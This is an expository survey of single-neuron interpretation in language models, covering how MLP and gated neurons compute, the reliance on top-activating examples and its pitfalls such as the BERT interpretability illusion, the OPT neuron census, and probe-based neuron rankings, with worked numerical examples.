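# Interpreting single neurons in language models: what they encode and why the method is disputed

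## What a neuron is and what it means to interpret one

Neuron interpretation is the attempt to say what the individual units inside an artificial neural network respond to and what effect they have. A language model is a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. GPT2-medium, a small one by present standards, has 98,304 of these units according to *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), and Google's Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Each unit outputs one number for every word or word fragment the model processes, and some of these numbers appear to follow a property of the text that a person can name. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi collected many such findings in their 2022 survey, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, including Karpathy and colleagues' 2015 discovery of units that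 became active inside quotation marks and brackets. They justify the work partly on practical grounds, since someone who knows which neurons matter for a prediction might correct a bias in the output or shrink a model by removing neurons it doesn't need.

### How a neuron computes its activation

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector at each position, so the vector is a running sum of everything the components have contributed so far. Researchers call this running sum the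 residual stream.

Gurnee and colleagues give the MLP block of a GPT2-type model as

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is a normalised copy of the residual stream at one position. The matrix W_in maps it into a wider hidden layer, often four times as wide, and b_in shifts each hidden coordinate by a constant. The nonlinearity σ then acts on each hidden coordinate separately. W_out maps the result back to the width of the residual stream, and b_out adds another constant. In GPT2, σ is the GeLU function, σ(z) = z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GeLU leaves large positive inputs nearly unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero.

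A neuron is one coordinate of that hidden layer, after the nonlinearity. Its activation is σ(w_in · x + b), where w_in is the neuron's row of W_in and b is its entry in b_in. Its contribution to the residual stream is its activation times w_out, the neuron's column of W_out. The block's output is the sum of these contributions over all neurons, plus b_out.

An invented model has a residual stream with four coordinates, which holds (3, −3, 3, −3) at one token. Normalising gives x = (1, −1, 1, −1). One of the model's neurons has input weights (2, −1, 1, 0), bias −1 and output weights (0.5, 0, −1, 0). The weighted sum is 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4, the bias brings it to 3, and GeLU returns 2.996, or about 3. The neuron therefore adds about (1.5, 0, −3, 0), which on its own would change the residual stream to (4.5, −3, 0, −3). At another token, where x = (−1, 1, 1, −1), the same neuron gets −2 − 1 + 1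 + 0 − 1 = −3, GeLU returns −0.004, and the neuron adds almost nothing. The text affects only which multiple of its output weights the neuron adds.

### Gated neurons and the two signs

Newer models mostly use a gated version of the block. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the variant in Llama and OLMo models, SwiGLU, in which a neuron has three weight vectors instead of two. Leaving out biases, its activation is

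Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where Swish(z) is z times the logistic function of z and has much the same shape as GeLU. (Gemma models put GeLU in its place.) The gate factor is large only when it is positive. The other factor has no nonlinearity around it and can be strongly negative, and then so is the product.

With x = (1, −1, 1, −1) again, let w_gate be (2, −1, 0, 0) and w_in be (0, 0, −1, 1). The gate sum is 3, Swish(3) is about 2.86, and the other sum is −2, so the activation is about 2.86 × (−2), or −5.7. At a token where x = (1, −1, −1, 1), the gate sum is still 3 but the other sum is +2, so the activation is about +5.7. The neuron therefore subtracts about 5.7 times its output vector from the residual stream in the first case and adds the same amount in the second.

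Those contexts may have little in common, so one description per neuron may not be enough. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, put a plus or minus after each Llama neuron they list, as in L23/N8079-, apparently to mark which sign the description covers. The two signs are sometimes related, as in a "switch" neuron that Sajjad and colleagues cite from an older translation network, which went positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones. The positive sign has no special standing in a gated neuron. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so training could as easily have produced the version with opposite signs. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as having fired when its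 activation is positive. This convention suits GPT2 well, but in a Llama model it discards every strongly negative activation.

### Why these coordinates and not others

Any vector space has infinitely many sets of axes, so we need a reason to study the ones a programmer happened to use. For the hidden layer of an MLP block, the reason is the nonlinearity σ. Suppose σ is the simpler ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, and the hidden layer holds (1, −1). ReLU turns this into (1, 0). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees first, the vector becomes (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The choice of axes therefore changes what the block computes, which gives us a reason to expect training to align useful distinctions with individual coordinates.

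Researchers call such a coordinate system a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues, following earlier work by Elhage and others, define it as one where the architecture encourages features to align with the coordinates by applying operations that a rotation would alter. Because the architecture only encourages this alignment, a coordinate may not represent a single thing, or anything a person could name.

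This reason does not apply to the residual stream. The blocks read from it and add to it through matrices, so (setting aside details of the normalisation) one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix to match, and get identical outputs. In theory, its coordinates should therefore be no more informative than random directions, but in practice they are not quite arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Anthropic researchers Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated observations that contradicted the theory. They provisionally blamed Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the updates for each coordinate separately, and confidently ruled out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic. So a residual-stream coordinate can carry some special information, but as a by-product of training.

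The choice of coordinates matters a great deal in practice. Arora and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest sets of units that preserve its preference between singular and plural verbs. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were hidden-layer activations than when they were coordinates of the block's output, after W_out has mixed the neurons together. They hypothesize that this is because only the hidden layer has a privileged basis. Earlier studies that compared "neurons" with other units had often used the output coordinates, and so had tested the option that needs larger sets.

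### One word for several objects

That confusion has a long history, because "neuron" has not always meant a hidden unit of an MLP block. Sajjad and colleagues used it for a single output dimension of any component, and noted that others call the same thing a feature, an expert or a unit. By their definition, a layer of BERT, a widely studied transformer from 2018, outputs 768 neurons, and each of its attention heads outputs 64. Many of the studies they reviewed also concern LSTMs, recurrent networks that predate the transformer. Three years later, Feldhus and Kopf reserved the word for the intermediate dimensions of the MLP block, which is now the common usage.

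Older and newer results are therefore often about different kinds of units. The 768 outputs of a BERT layer are residual-stream coordinates, so the architectural argument does not apply to them. The units of an LSTM do pass through nonlinearities one by one, but an LSTM has a different architecture from a transformer. A finding that BERT spreads grammatical knowledge over many output "neurons" does not show how widely that knowledge is spread over the hidden units of its MLP blocks.

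The term "concept" is defined even more loosely. Sajjad and colleagues start from the idea of a coherent fragment of knowledge, but their working definition is a group of words that share a linguistic property, such as words ending in "-ed", gerunds or names of cities. Feldhus and Kopf use the term for a description, in terms people can understand, of a pattern the model has learned to represent. Under both definitions, a concept is something a person can name. The 2022 survey lists as an open problem that models may sort language by categories people have no name for.

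A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *NeuronScope* (2026), which presents a method for splitting up polysemantic neurons, describes one whose activating texts form two clusters, one about causation and the other about the use of prepositions. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. But whether a neuron counts as polysemantic also depends on how finely one divides concepts. The 2022 survey includes a unit that responded to "camera", "laptop" and "cables", which are one concept if electronic goods count as a concept and three otherwise. Poerner and colleagues generated new texts for another unit, which had seemed to detect horse racing, and found that it responded to racing in general.

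### What interpreters are after

The 2022 survey sorts the field's aims by what a researcher starts with. Someone who starts with a concept, such as the past tense, wants to rank neurons by how closely they are tied to it. Someone who starts with a neuron wants to find the concepts it represents. A researcher may also start with no concept and look for neurons that carry similar information, in order to learn how a network distributes its knowledge or how much of it is redundant. All of these approaches represent a neuron as a list of its activations, one for each word in a chosen dataset, so the contents of that dataset limit what researchers can discover about the neuron.

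Sajjad and colleagues distinguish focused neurons, which each learn a single concept on their own, from group neurons, which represent a concept only in combination. They report that in translation networks, Dalvi and colleagues found a few neurons were enough for small closed classes such as articles or the months of the year, while nouns involved many. Inspecting neurons one at a time will miss a concept held by a group, and testing every possible group is computationally infeasible.

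The survey divides the methods into five families.

| Family | What the researcher does | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Visualization | Displays a neuron's activations over sentences and looks for a pattern | Subjective; too slow for a whole network; confusing when a neuron has several roles |
| Corpus-based | Measures how a neuron's activations and a concept occur together across many texts | Takes neurons one at a time and misses groups |
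| Probing-based | Trains a small classifier to predict a concept from activations and ranks neurons by their weight in it | Needs labelled data, hence concepts fixed in advance; the classifier may memorise the task |
| Causation-based | Changes an activation, or estimates its influence from gradients, and relates it to the model's prediction | Can only approximate the search for groups; influence alone does not reveal the concept |
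| Miscellaneous | Generates texts that excite a neuron, factorises or clusters activations, or matches neurons across models | Leaves it to a person to explain the result |

Methods for interpreting neurons can be compared on seven attributes: scope (whether the result holds over a body of text or for a single example), input, output, scalability, the need for a human in the loop, the need for labelled data, and causation (whether the interpretation is connected to the model's predictions). Causation matters most when judging a claim about a neuron. Visualization, corpus statistics and probes can all show that a neuron contains information about the past tense, but not that the model uses it. Sajjad and colleagues found that most studies left causation out of both their method and their evaluation. They add that different methods may select different neurons, and that without a standard benchmark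 even two studies of the same model are hard to compare.

Feldhus and Kopf survey a later approach, in which a second language model is given texts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short description such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". This removes the main restriction on probes, the need to draw up a list of concepts beforehand. It also introduces a new source of error, because the wording depends on the prompt and on the model that writes it, and the descriptions tend to be too broad.

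Besides neurons, their survey covers attention heads, circuits (small subnetworks that carry out one behaviour) and the learned features of sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations in other units. Much of it concerns how to check a description, and they sort these methods into five families too: predicting activations from the description, testing which inputs the unit responds to, intervening and watching the output, measuring similarity to a known label, and asking people. They leave out purely mathematical analyses, and most of the work they review is on English. Like the earlier survey, this one ends with a call for a benchmark with agreed answers, which the field had evidently not produced in the meantime.

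### The two disputes

Work from 2026 has reopened the question of whether a neuron has one meaning, which had seemed settled for some years. Gurnee and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neurons are well known to be often polysemantic, and Feldhus and Kopf regard this as a fundamental challenge to the neuron as a unit of interpretation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, networks that researchers train to imitate an MLP block with more interpretable units, and finds that in late layers over half of the activity comes from units that closely match a single neuron. The transcoders were still better at recovering fine-grained concepts. Cammarata argues in a 2026 proposal that much apparent polysemanticity is really generalization across related patterns, and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) takes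 this proposal as its motivation. If Cammarata is right, some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things have one meaning that nobody has yet put into words. This is hard to refute because a sufficiently ingenious reader can find something in common among almost any set of texts, so testing it requires methods that do not rely on the reader's ingenuity.

The other dispute is whether findings about one model's neurons apply to other models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that if the same mechanisms recur, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of them and consult it for each new model, but that if every model is different, months of manual work on one network's details would be a poor use of time. They compared models under conditions that favour agreement: the models had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting point. Between 1 and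 5 per cent of the neurons had a close counterpart in the other models.

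## Evidence from the text that activates a neuron

The most direct way to get an idea of what a neuron encodes is to read the text that activates it most. A researcher runs a corpus (a large collection of texts) through the model, records the neuron's activation at every token, sorts the tokens by activation, and reads the top ten or twenty, each with a few words of context. If the excerpts share a property, the researcher names it and takes it to be what the neuron encodes. Many automated descriptions of neurons start from the same kind of list.

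### Early findings in recurrent networks

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code. They coloured each character of a passage by the value of one memory cell. One cell's value was high at the start of each line and fell with every character until the next line break. Other cells were active inside quotation marks, comments or the brackets after an "if", and the value of one rose as the code became more deeply indented. Training passed error signals back over only 100 characters, yet one cell stayed active through a quotation of about 230. The researchers hypothesize that it learned from shorter quotations and generalised to longer ones. Colouring whole passages shows where a cell is inactive as well as where it is active. But the researchers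 chose which cells to display, so their examples don't show how common such cells are.

In *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016), Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi turned the search for the text that most activates a unit into a routine procedure called "top K contexts". Their model contained two recurrent networks that processed image captions, one predicting the next word and the other predicting features of the image. They recorded every hidden unit's activation at every word and ranked each unit's values, stating their assumption that high activation indicates importance. The top contexts of one unit in the word-predicting network all paired a vehicle with a verb of movement, as in "other cars driving".

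Some units depended on more than the current phrase. In a caption about broccoli on a plate with potatoes, one unit in the image network was moderately active at "broccoli", less active at "on a", and most active at "potatoes". Kádár and colleagues found this pattern, which a sorted list doesn't show, by plotting the activation word by word. But they plotted only sentences in the top tenth of the unit's activations, so the plots leave out its behaviour on most captions.

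Reading such lists by hand is slow. Sajjad and colleagues describe an alternative by Na and others, who parsed the sentences that most activated a neuron into words and phrases, then built synthetic sentences around each one. They concluded that the neuron encoded the words and phrases whose synthetic sentences activated it most. Many of these sentences were ungrammatical, so a neuron that merely responds to repetition could be mistaken for one that encodes a particular word or phrase.

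### Generating text instead of searching for it

A corpus search can find only text that the corpus contains. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, generated new text by gradient ascent. They started from an arbitrary input and repeatedly made small changes calculated to raise a unit's activation. This works well for images because pixel values vary continuously, but words are discrete. When they adjusted word vectors directly, the resulting vectors were far from those of any real word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the nearest one (vectors pointing in the same direction would score 1).

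Their solution was to feed the network a weighted mixture of all the words in its vocabulary at each position. The weights are

softmax((log p + g) / τ)

where p is the current probability of each word, g is random noise, and τ is a temperature. At a high temperature the input blends many words. As the researchers lower τ, a single word takes nearly all the weight. The texts they produced in this way activated the chosen units more strongly than the best examples from the corpus.

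They tested the method on a reimplementation of Kádár's model. One unit computes the model's score for "race" as the next word. The corpus example that activated it most was "finish line at a horse" (9.45), which suggests that the unit is about horse racing. The generated text, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" (the misspelling comes from the model's dictionary), activated it more strongly, at 13.32. This is one of the few cases where an interpretation can be checked, because we know independently that this output unit should respond to any context in which "race" is a likely next word. The interpretation suggested by the corpus search was therefore too narrow.

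Generation also showed that units in the image network mostly ignore words like "the" and "on". This doesn't show up in a corpus search because every natural caption contains such words. But the generated text is often nonsense, as Sajjad and colleagues point out, and hard to interpret by itself. It may also activate a unit in a way that no ordinary text does. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) later applied the approach to BERT without requiring the generated inputs to correspond to single words.

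### A census of neurons in the OPT models

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted activations instead of reading examples. They studied MLP neurons, in the sense used here, in OPT, a family of openly available transformers with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's output is either exactly zero or positive, and "active" needs no chosen threshold. The texts included encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems, online discussions and code.

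| Kind of neuron | Criterion | Position in the network | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | Never active on more than 20 million tokens | First half only; over 70 per cent of neurons in some layers of the 66b model | More in larger models |
| Token detector | One to five tokens account for at least 95 per cent of its activations, and it is active at least 95 per cent of the time each appears | Voita and colleagues searched the first half | More in larger models; 5,351 in the 66b model |
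| Trigram detector | The same two tests, with up to 50 three-token sequences | First half, as above | Sharp rise at 30b in the number of sequences covered |
| Positional | Activation depends strongly on the token's position in the text | One wave in roughly the first third, another in the rest | Regular on-off bands in small models, coarser patterns in large ones |

A dead neuron may respond to something too rare to appear in 20 million tokens. The paper suggests that early layers handle simple patterns, few enough for a large model to dedicate neurons to them, while later layers handle fine-grained meanings that are too numerous for each to have dedicated neurons.

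A typical token detector is active for "title", "titles" and "Title". In the 66b model, no layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together cover over 10,000 because each layer mostly covers tokens that the layers below it missed. Only about one in 440 of the model's roughly 2.4 million MLP neurons (64 layers of 36,864) is a token detector. Over 80 per cent of the detectors have output weights that point away from the tokens that trigger them, which suggests that these neurons help to remove the current word from the residual stream.

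To find positional neurons, Voita and colleagues computed the mutual information between a neuron's being active and the position of the token:

I = (1/T) Σ [f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f))]

The sum runs over the T = 2,048 positions, f_p is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position p, and f is its overall share. They kept neurons with I above 0.05. Suppose a neuron is active on 60 per cent of tokens in the first half of a text and 40 per cent in the second. With natural logarithms, I is about 0.02, so the neuron is excluded. If the shares were 70 and 30 per cent, I would be about 0.08 and the neuron would be kept.

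In the second layer of the 125m model, ten such neurons respond to different ranges of positions that together cover every position. A list of top excerpts would be useless for these neurons because the excerpts would have only their position in common, and a reader might invent a theme for them.

The 350m model is an exception because it has no dead neurons and its neurons are not sparse in the way the other models' are. It applies layer normalisation after each block instead of before, and Voita and colleagues conclude that such seemingly minor details can affect how interpretable neurons are. The census depends on features that can be listed exhaustively, such as tokens and positions. It also depends on ReLU outputting exact zeros, which GeLU and gated neurons do not do.

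### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Broader concepts still require someone to read examples, and those examples can mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) searched several datasets for the text that most activated unit 221 in BERT's final layer. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top results were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, the top results began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out objects such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each list on its own would have supported a confident label, even though the model was the same each time.

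The "neurons" here are the 768 coordinates of the final vector at a special token that BERT uses to represent a whole sentence, so each neuron has one activation per sentence. They are different from MLP neurons.

To see how general the effect was, the researchers collected 624,712 sentences from four corpora and built an annotation tool that showed ten at a time. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen unit, the top ten for a random direction (a randomly weighted combination of all the coordinates), or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, marking any pattern they found and the sentences that fitted it. They knew which corpus the set came from but not whether its sentences were random.

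| Set of ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average number fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a unit | 20 of 25 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) | 5.05 |

The patterns in the top sentences were therefore mostly real, but they changed with the corpus. The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four corpora.

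Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. One is that each corpus covers only a small part of English. A linear classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from using BERT's vectors, so the top sentences in different corpora come from different regions of the vector space. When the researchers compared corpora in pairs, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped only 38 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, one corpus's top ten activations were all stronger than the other's, so the top ten sentences from the two combined would all have come from that corpus. Researchers therefore have to look at each corpus separately instead of only merging them.

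Another explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The neighbours of whichever sentence lies furthest along a direction will also lie far along it, and they will tend to share its subject even if the direction has no meaning. To test this, the researchers compared the similarities among the top ten sentences with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. The overlap between the two distributions averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one (p = 0.0004). They conclude that the patterns come primarily from these neighbourhoods. But both scores are very low on a scale from 0 to 1, so the comparison is better evidence that neighbourhoods contribute than that they explain nearly everything. Unusual sentences also matter, since the most isolated 1 per cent of Quora questions filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places, but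 the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them.

The last explanation is that people see patterns too readily. The average number of patterns per set ranged from 0.56 for one annotator to 1.6 for another.

The study did find some directions with a stable meaning. For each unit, the researchers split sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single corpus, it did so for 23 to 30 per cent of unit-word pairs, against 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed the pattern in all four corpora, though this is still far more than chance would produce.

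The same experiment could give a different result on neurons in the MLP's hidden layer. The tested coordinates belong to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis by design, so it is unsurprising that random directions did just as well. Narrow corpora are a problem whichever unit one studies.

### What the top examples leave out

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) accepts the point about datasets but argues that the illusion also arose because Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only at highly activating inputs. These inputs can show that a concept is present when the neuron is strongly active, but not how the neuron responds to other inputs that contain the concept.

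The examples that activate a neuron most strongly can misrepresent what it usually responds to. A neuron active on 2 per cent of a million tokens fires 20,000 times, so the top 20 examples are 0.1 per cent of its activations. Suppose that 1,000 of these activations occur at song titles, each with a value around 5, and 19,000 at dates, each with a value around 1. The top 20 will all be song titles, although dates account for 95 per cent of the activations. Dates still account for 79 per cent (19,000 out of 24,000) if we weight each activation by its size, to reflect that a neuron's contribution to the residual stream is proportional to its activation.

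Twenty examples drawn at random from all 20,000 would contain about 19 dates and one song title. Random sampling has the opposite weakness of missing rare patterns. A sample of 20 would include no song title 36 per cent of the time, and would miss a pattern behind 1 per cent of activations 82 per cent of the time. The remedy is to divide the activation range into bands, sample from each, and repeat this in several corpora.

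Researchers have often done only part of this. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its examples from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each set of top examples came from at least two of them. This partly protects against a narrow corpus, but the study left activations below the maximum range for future work. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) samples texts at several percentiles of a neuron's activations, groups them by similarity and writes a separate description for each group. These percentiles are all high, so it still omits moderate activations.

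Even a good sample shows only how a neuron responds to the population of texts it was drawn from. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the choice of dataset an overlooked source of instability. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) argues that a neuron's response is a distribution over a chosen population of texts, and that nobody can specify this population exactly when the passages come from a corpus. His alternative for Python code is to generate prompts in which a construct such as a "for" loop stays fixed while names, nesting and length vary at the rates found in 253,398 real files.

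He generates each set of prompts twice and treats the difference between the two results as measurement noise. To separate a response to loops from a response to the word "for", he also subtracts the neuron's average response to the same word in another role, such as inside a comment. This is easier in Python than in English because a programming language has a complete grammar that lists its constructs.

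### Meaning that changes with activation level

Sampling text across the range of activations has shown that some neurons' apparent meaning depends on how active they are. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes neuron 2461 in the first layer of a model in which most weights are zero. Before the GeLU nonlinearity, its value averages −2.0. The highest values, between 3.5 and 3.9, fall mainly on verbs of speech such as "announced" and "whispered", and the lowest, between −7.2 and −6.4, mainly on "is" and "are". Of these two responses, only the one to speech verbs has much effect on the rest of the model. GeLU turns −2 into about −0.05 and −7 into practically zero, so the neuron's output for "is" is almost the same as for an average word.

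In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) propose that each concept occupies its own range of a unit's activations. Their concepts are labels from classification datasets, such as "sports" and "business" in a collection of news articles. What they call neurons are coordinates of each layer's hidden state. They plotted a unit's activations separately for each label and found roughly bell-shaped curves with different averages. The curves overlapped little for the units most strongly tied to a label and heavily for the rest. In GPT-2, the curves began to separate only around the fifth or sixth layer.

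For unit 1525 in Llama-3.2-3B, articles near the middle of the science and technology curve were about microprocessors. Articles near the top mixed technology with business, such as a report on Wi-Fi subscription plans, and those near the bottom mixed it with sport and world affairs.

To test the idea, Haider and colleagues gave each concept the range μ ± 2.5σ, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the unit's activations on texts with that label. They then set activations inside the range to zero and compared this with zeroing the whole unit. With half of GPT-2's units selected, the two methods cut accuracy on the target news section by 85 and 87 percentage points. Accuracy on the other sections fell by 6 points with the range method and 16 with the whole-unit method. In Llama, with 30 per cent of units selected, these losses on other sections were 48 and 66 points. If the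 ranges were separate, zeroing one would not affect accuracy on the other sections, so a loss of 48 points means that they overlap a great deal.

The bell curves may not carry over to MLP neurons either. After GeLU, a neuron's activation can never fall below about −0.17, which rules out a symmetric curve centered near zero unless the curve is very narrow. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) also disputes the general idea, arguing that a neuron's categories overlap across segments of its activation range instead of each having its own. But it describes tokens with very high activations as less mixed in meaning. If that is right, the top examples are the part of a neuron's activity most likely to make it seem to have one meaning.

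*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar case in image models. Generated images that weakly activate one learned feature show green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, while images that strongly activate it show a tennis ball, whatever the background. Someone who saw only the strongly activating images would conclude that the feature detects tennis balls.

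### From a pattern to a claim about the neuron

A shared pattern in the activating text gives a researcher a hypothesis. To claim that unit 221 detects questions about songs, one would also need to know how often it is inactive on such questions and active on others. The 95 per cent rules in the OPT census cover both, but only for tokens and short sequences. *Position* (2026) recommends testing an explanation on texts that keep the supposed concept and remove other cues that usually accompany it. The Quora questions about songs contained titles in nested quotation marks, and annotators found several units whose top examples shared that feature. One could test unit 221 by asking about songs without quotation marks and by putting quotation marks in questions about other subjects.

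Even a neuron that passed such a test might have no influence on what the model does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that plausible explanations drawn from top examples are not enough to identify the basic units of a network's computation. The BERT study supports this, since random directions produced patterns as often as real coordinates did, even though nothing in the model singles those directions out.

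## Evidence from statistical association with a chosen concept

Researchers can also start with a concept, such as plural number, instead of a neuron. They take a text in which every word is labeled for the concept, record each neuron's activation at each word, and rank the neurons by how closely their activations follow the labels. Because the labels also cover words without the concept, the ranking can account both for a neuron's failures to activate when the concept is present and for its activations when the concept is absent. Most of the available labels are for grammatical features.

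### Scoring neurons one at a time

The simplest score measures the overlap between the sentences that activate a neuron and the sentences that contain a concept. As Sajjad and colleagues describe, Mu and Andreas (2020) counted a neuron as active in a sentence when its activation exceeded a threshold. Their score, intersection over union, is the number of sentences in both groups divided by the number in at least one. If a concept occurs in 1,000 sentences and a neuron is active in 800, of which 600 contain the concept, the score is 600 / 1,200, or 0.5. Mu and Andreas also joined concepts with logical operators to find compound concepts that fit a neuron better. In a model that judges how two sentences relate, they found a neuron that was active for contradictions when the first sentence contained the word "man".

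This count depends on the threshold. Suau and others avoided choosing a threshold by using the activation itself as a prediction score and computing its average precision, which is high when words with the concept are mostly near the top of a list sorted from highest to lowest activation.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, proposed an even simpler method, which compares averages. For each label z they compute q(z), the average activation vector of all words with that label. The neurons' scores are then

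r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

where the sum runs over pairs of labels and the absolute value applies to each neuron separately. With only two labels, a neuron's score is the distance between its two averages. An invented example with three neurons and four words shows how this works:

| Word | Label | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | singular | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| house | singular | 0.3 | 6 | 1.0 |
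| dogs | plural | 1.1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| trees | plural | 1.3 | 9 | 1.0 |
| Difference of averages | | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

Neuron 2 ranks first, but neuron 1 is the better detector. Any threshold between 0.3 and 1.1 on neuron 1 classifies all four words correctly, while no threshold on neuron 2 gets more than three right. Neuron 2 has the highest score only because its values vary more. Dividing each difference by the neuron's standard deviation over the four words gives 1.96, 0.54 and 1.15, which moves neuron 1 to the top and neuron 2 to the bottom. Sajjad and colleagues recommend normalising activations before any neuron probing, because the variance of neurons differs strikingly between layers.

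A similar subtraction is still in use, in Wilam's 2026 profiles of Python constructs.

### Ranking neurons by the weights of a probe

A linear probe, or classifier, gives each neuron a weight for each label, and the size of the weight can serve as a measure of the neuron's importance. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained such probes by minimising

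L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(l_i | x_i) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

The first term is small when the probe gives a high probability to the correct label l_i of each word x_i. The second adds up the absolute values of the weights θ (the L1 penalty), and the third adds up their squares (the L2 penalty). The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

The choice of penalty affects which neurons rank highest. Suppose that neurons A and B both follow the concept, that B's signal is 0.9 times as strong as A's, and that the probe must produce a total signal of 2. The L1 penalty is smallest, at 2, with a weight of 2 on A and nothing on B. Using B alone would raise it to 2.22. The L2 penalty is 4 with a weight of 2 on A alone, but only 2.21 with weights of about 1.10 on A and 0.99 on B. From the same activations, a researcher would therefore report only A with L1 but both neurons with L2.

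Dalvi and colleagues combined the two penalties, a method known as the elastic net, to find individual neurons as well as groups of correlated ones. Sajjad and colleagues caution that nobody had tested how well this combination handles groups.

The networks in the study were LSTMs, some trained to translate and others to predict the next word, and the "neurons" were dimensions of their hidden states. Automatic taggers supplied most of the labels. On English parts of speech, the probe of a translation network tagged 93.5 per cent of words correctly, compared with 91.6 per cent for a baseline that gave every word its most frequent tag without using any neurons. In French, two of the four probes did worse than this baseline.

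To check the rankings, Dalvi and colleagues kept only the top or bottom 10 per cent of neurons. They first set all the others to zero and reused the original probe, then trained a new probe on the neurons they had kept. These are the percentages of English words that each probe labelled correctly:

| Task and network | All neurons | Top 10%, old probe | Bottom 10%, old probe | Top 10%, new probe | Bottom 10%, new probe |
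|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, translation | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| Semantic categories, translation | 90.1 | 51.5 | 16.3 | 85.6 | 73.4 |
| Parts of speech, next word | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
| Semantic categories, next word | 86.0 | 49.7 | 21.9 | 78.9 | 67.8 |

The bottom neurons look almost useless with the old probe, partly because it gave them tiny weights. A new probe recovers most of the information from them. The top neurons still do better in every row, so the ranking is meaningful, but a low rank does not show that a neuron lacks information about the concept.

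### How many neurons a concept takes

The same weights can be used to estimate how widely a network spreads each concept across its neurons. Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons that together held 25 per cent of the total weight for a label, and based their contrast between closed classes and nouns on this count. In the translation networks, the count was several dozen for nouns, verbs and adjectives (open classes, which keep gaining new members). It was fewer than ten for question adverbs such as "where", German postpositions and the mark at the end of a sentence, and only a couple for the months of the year.

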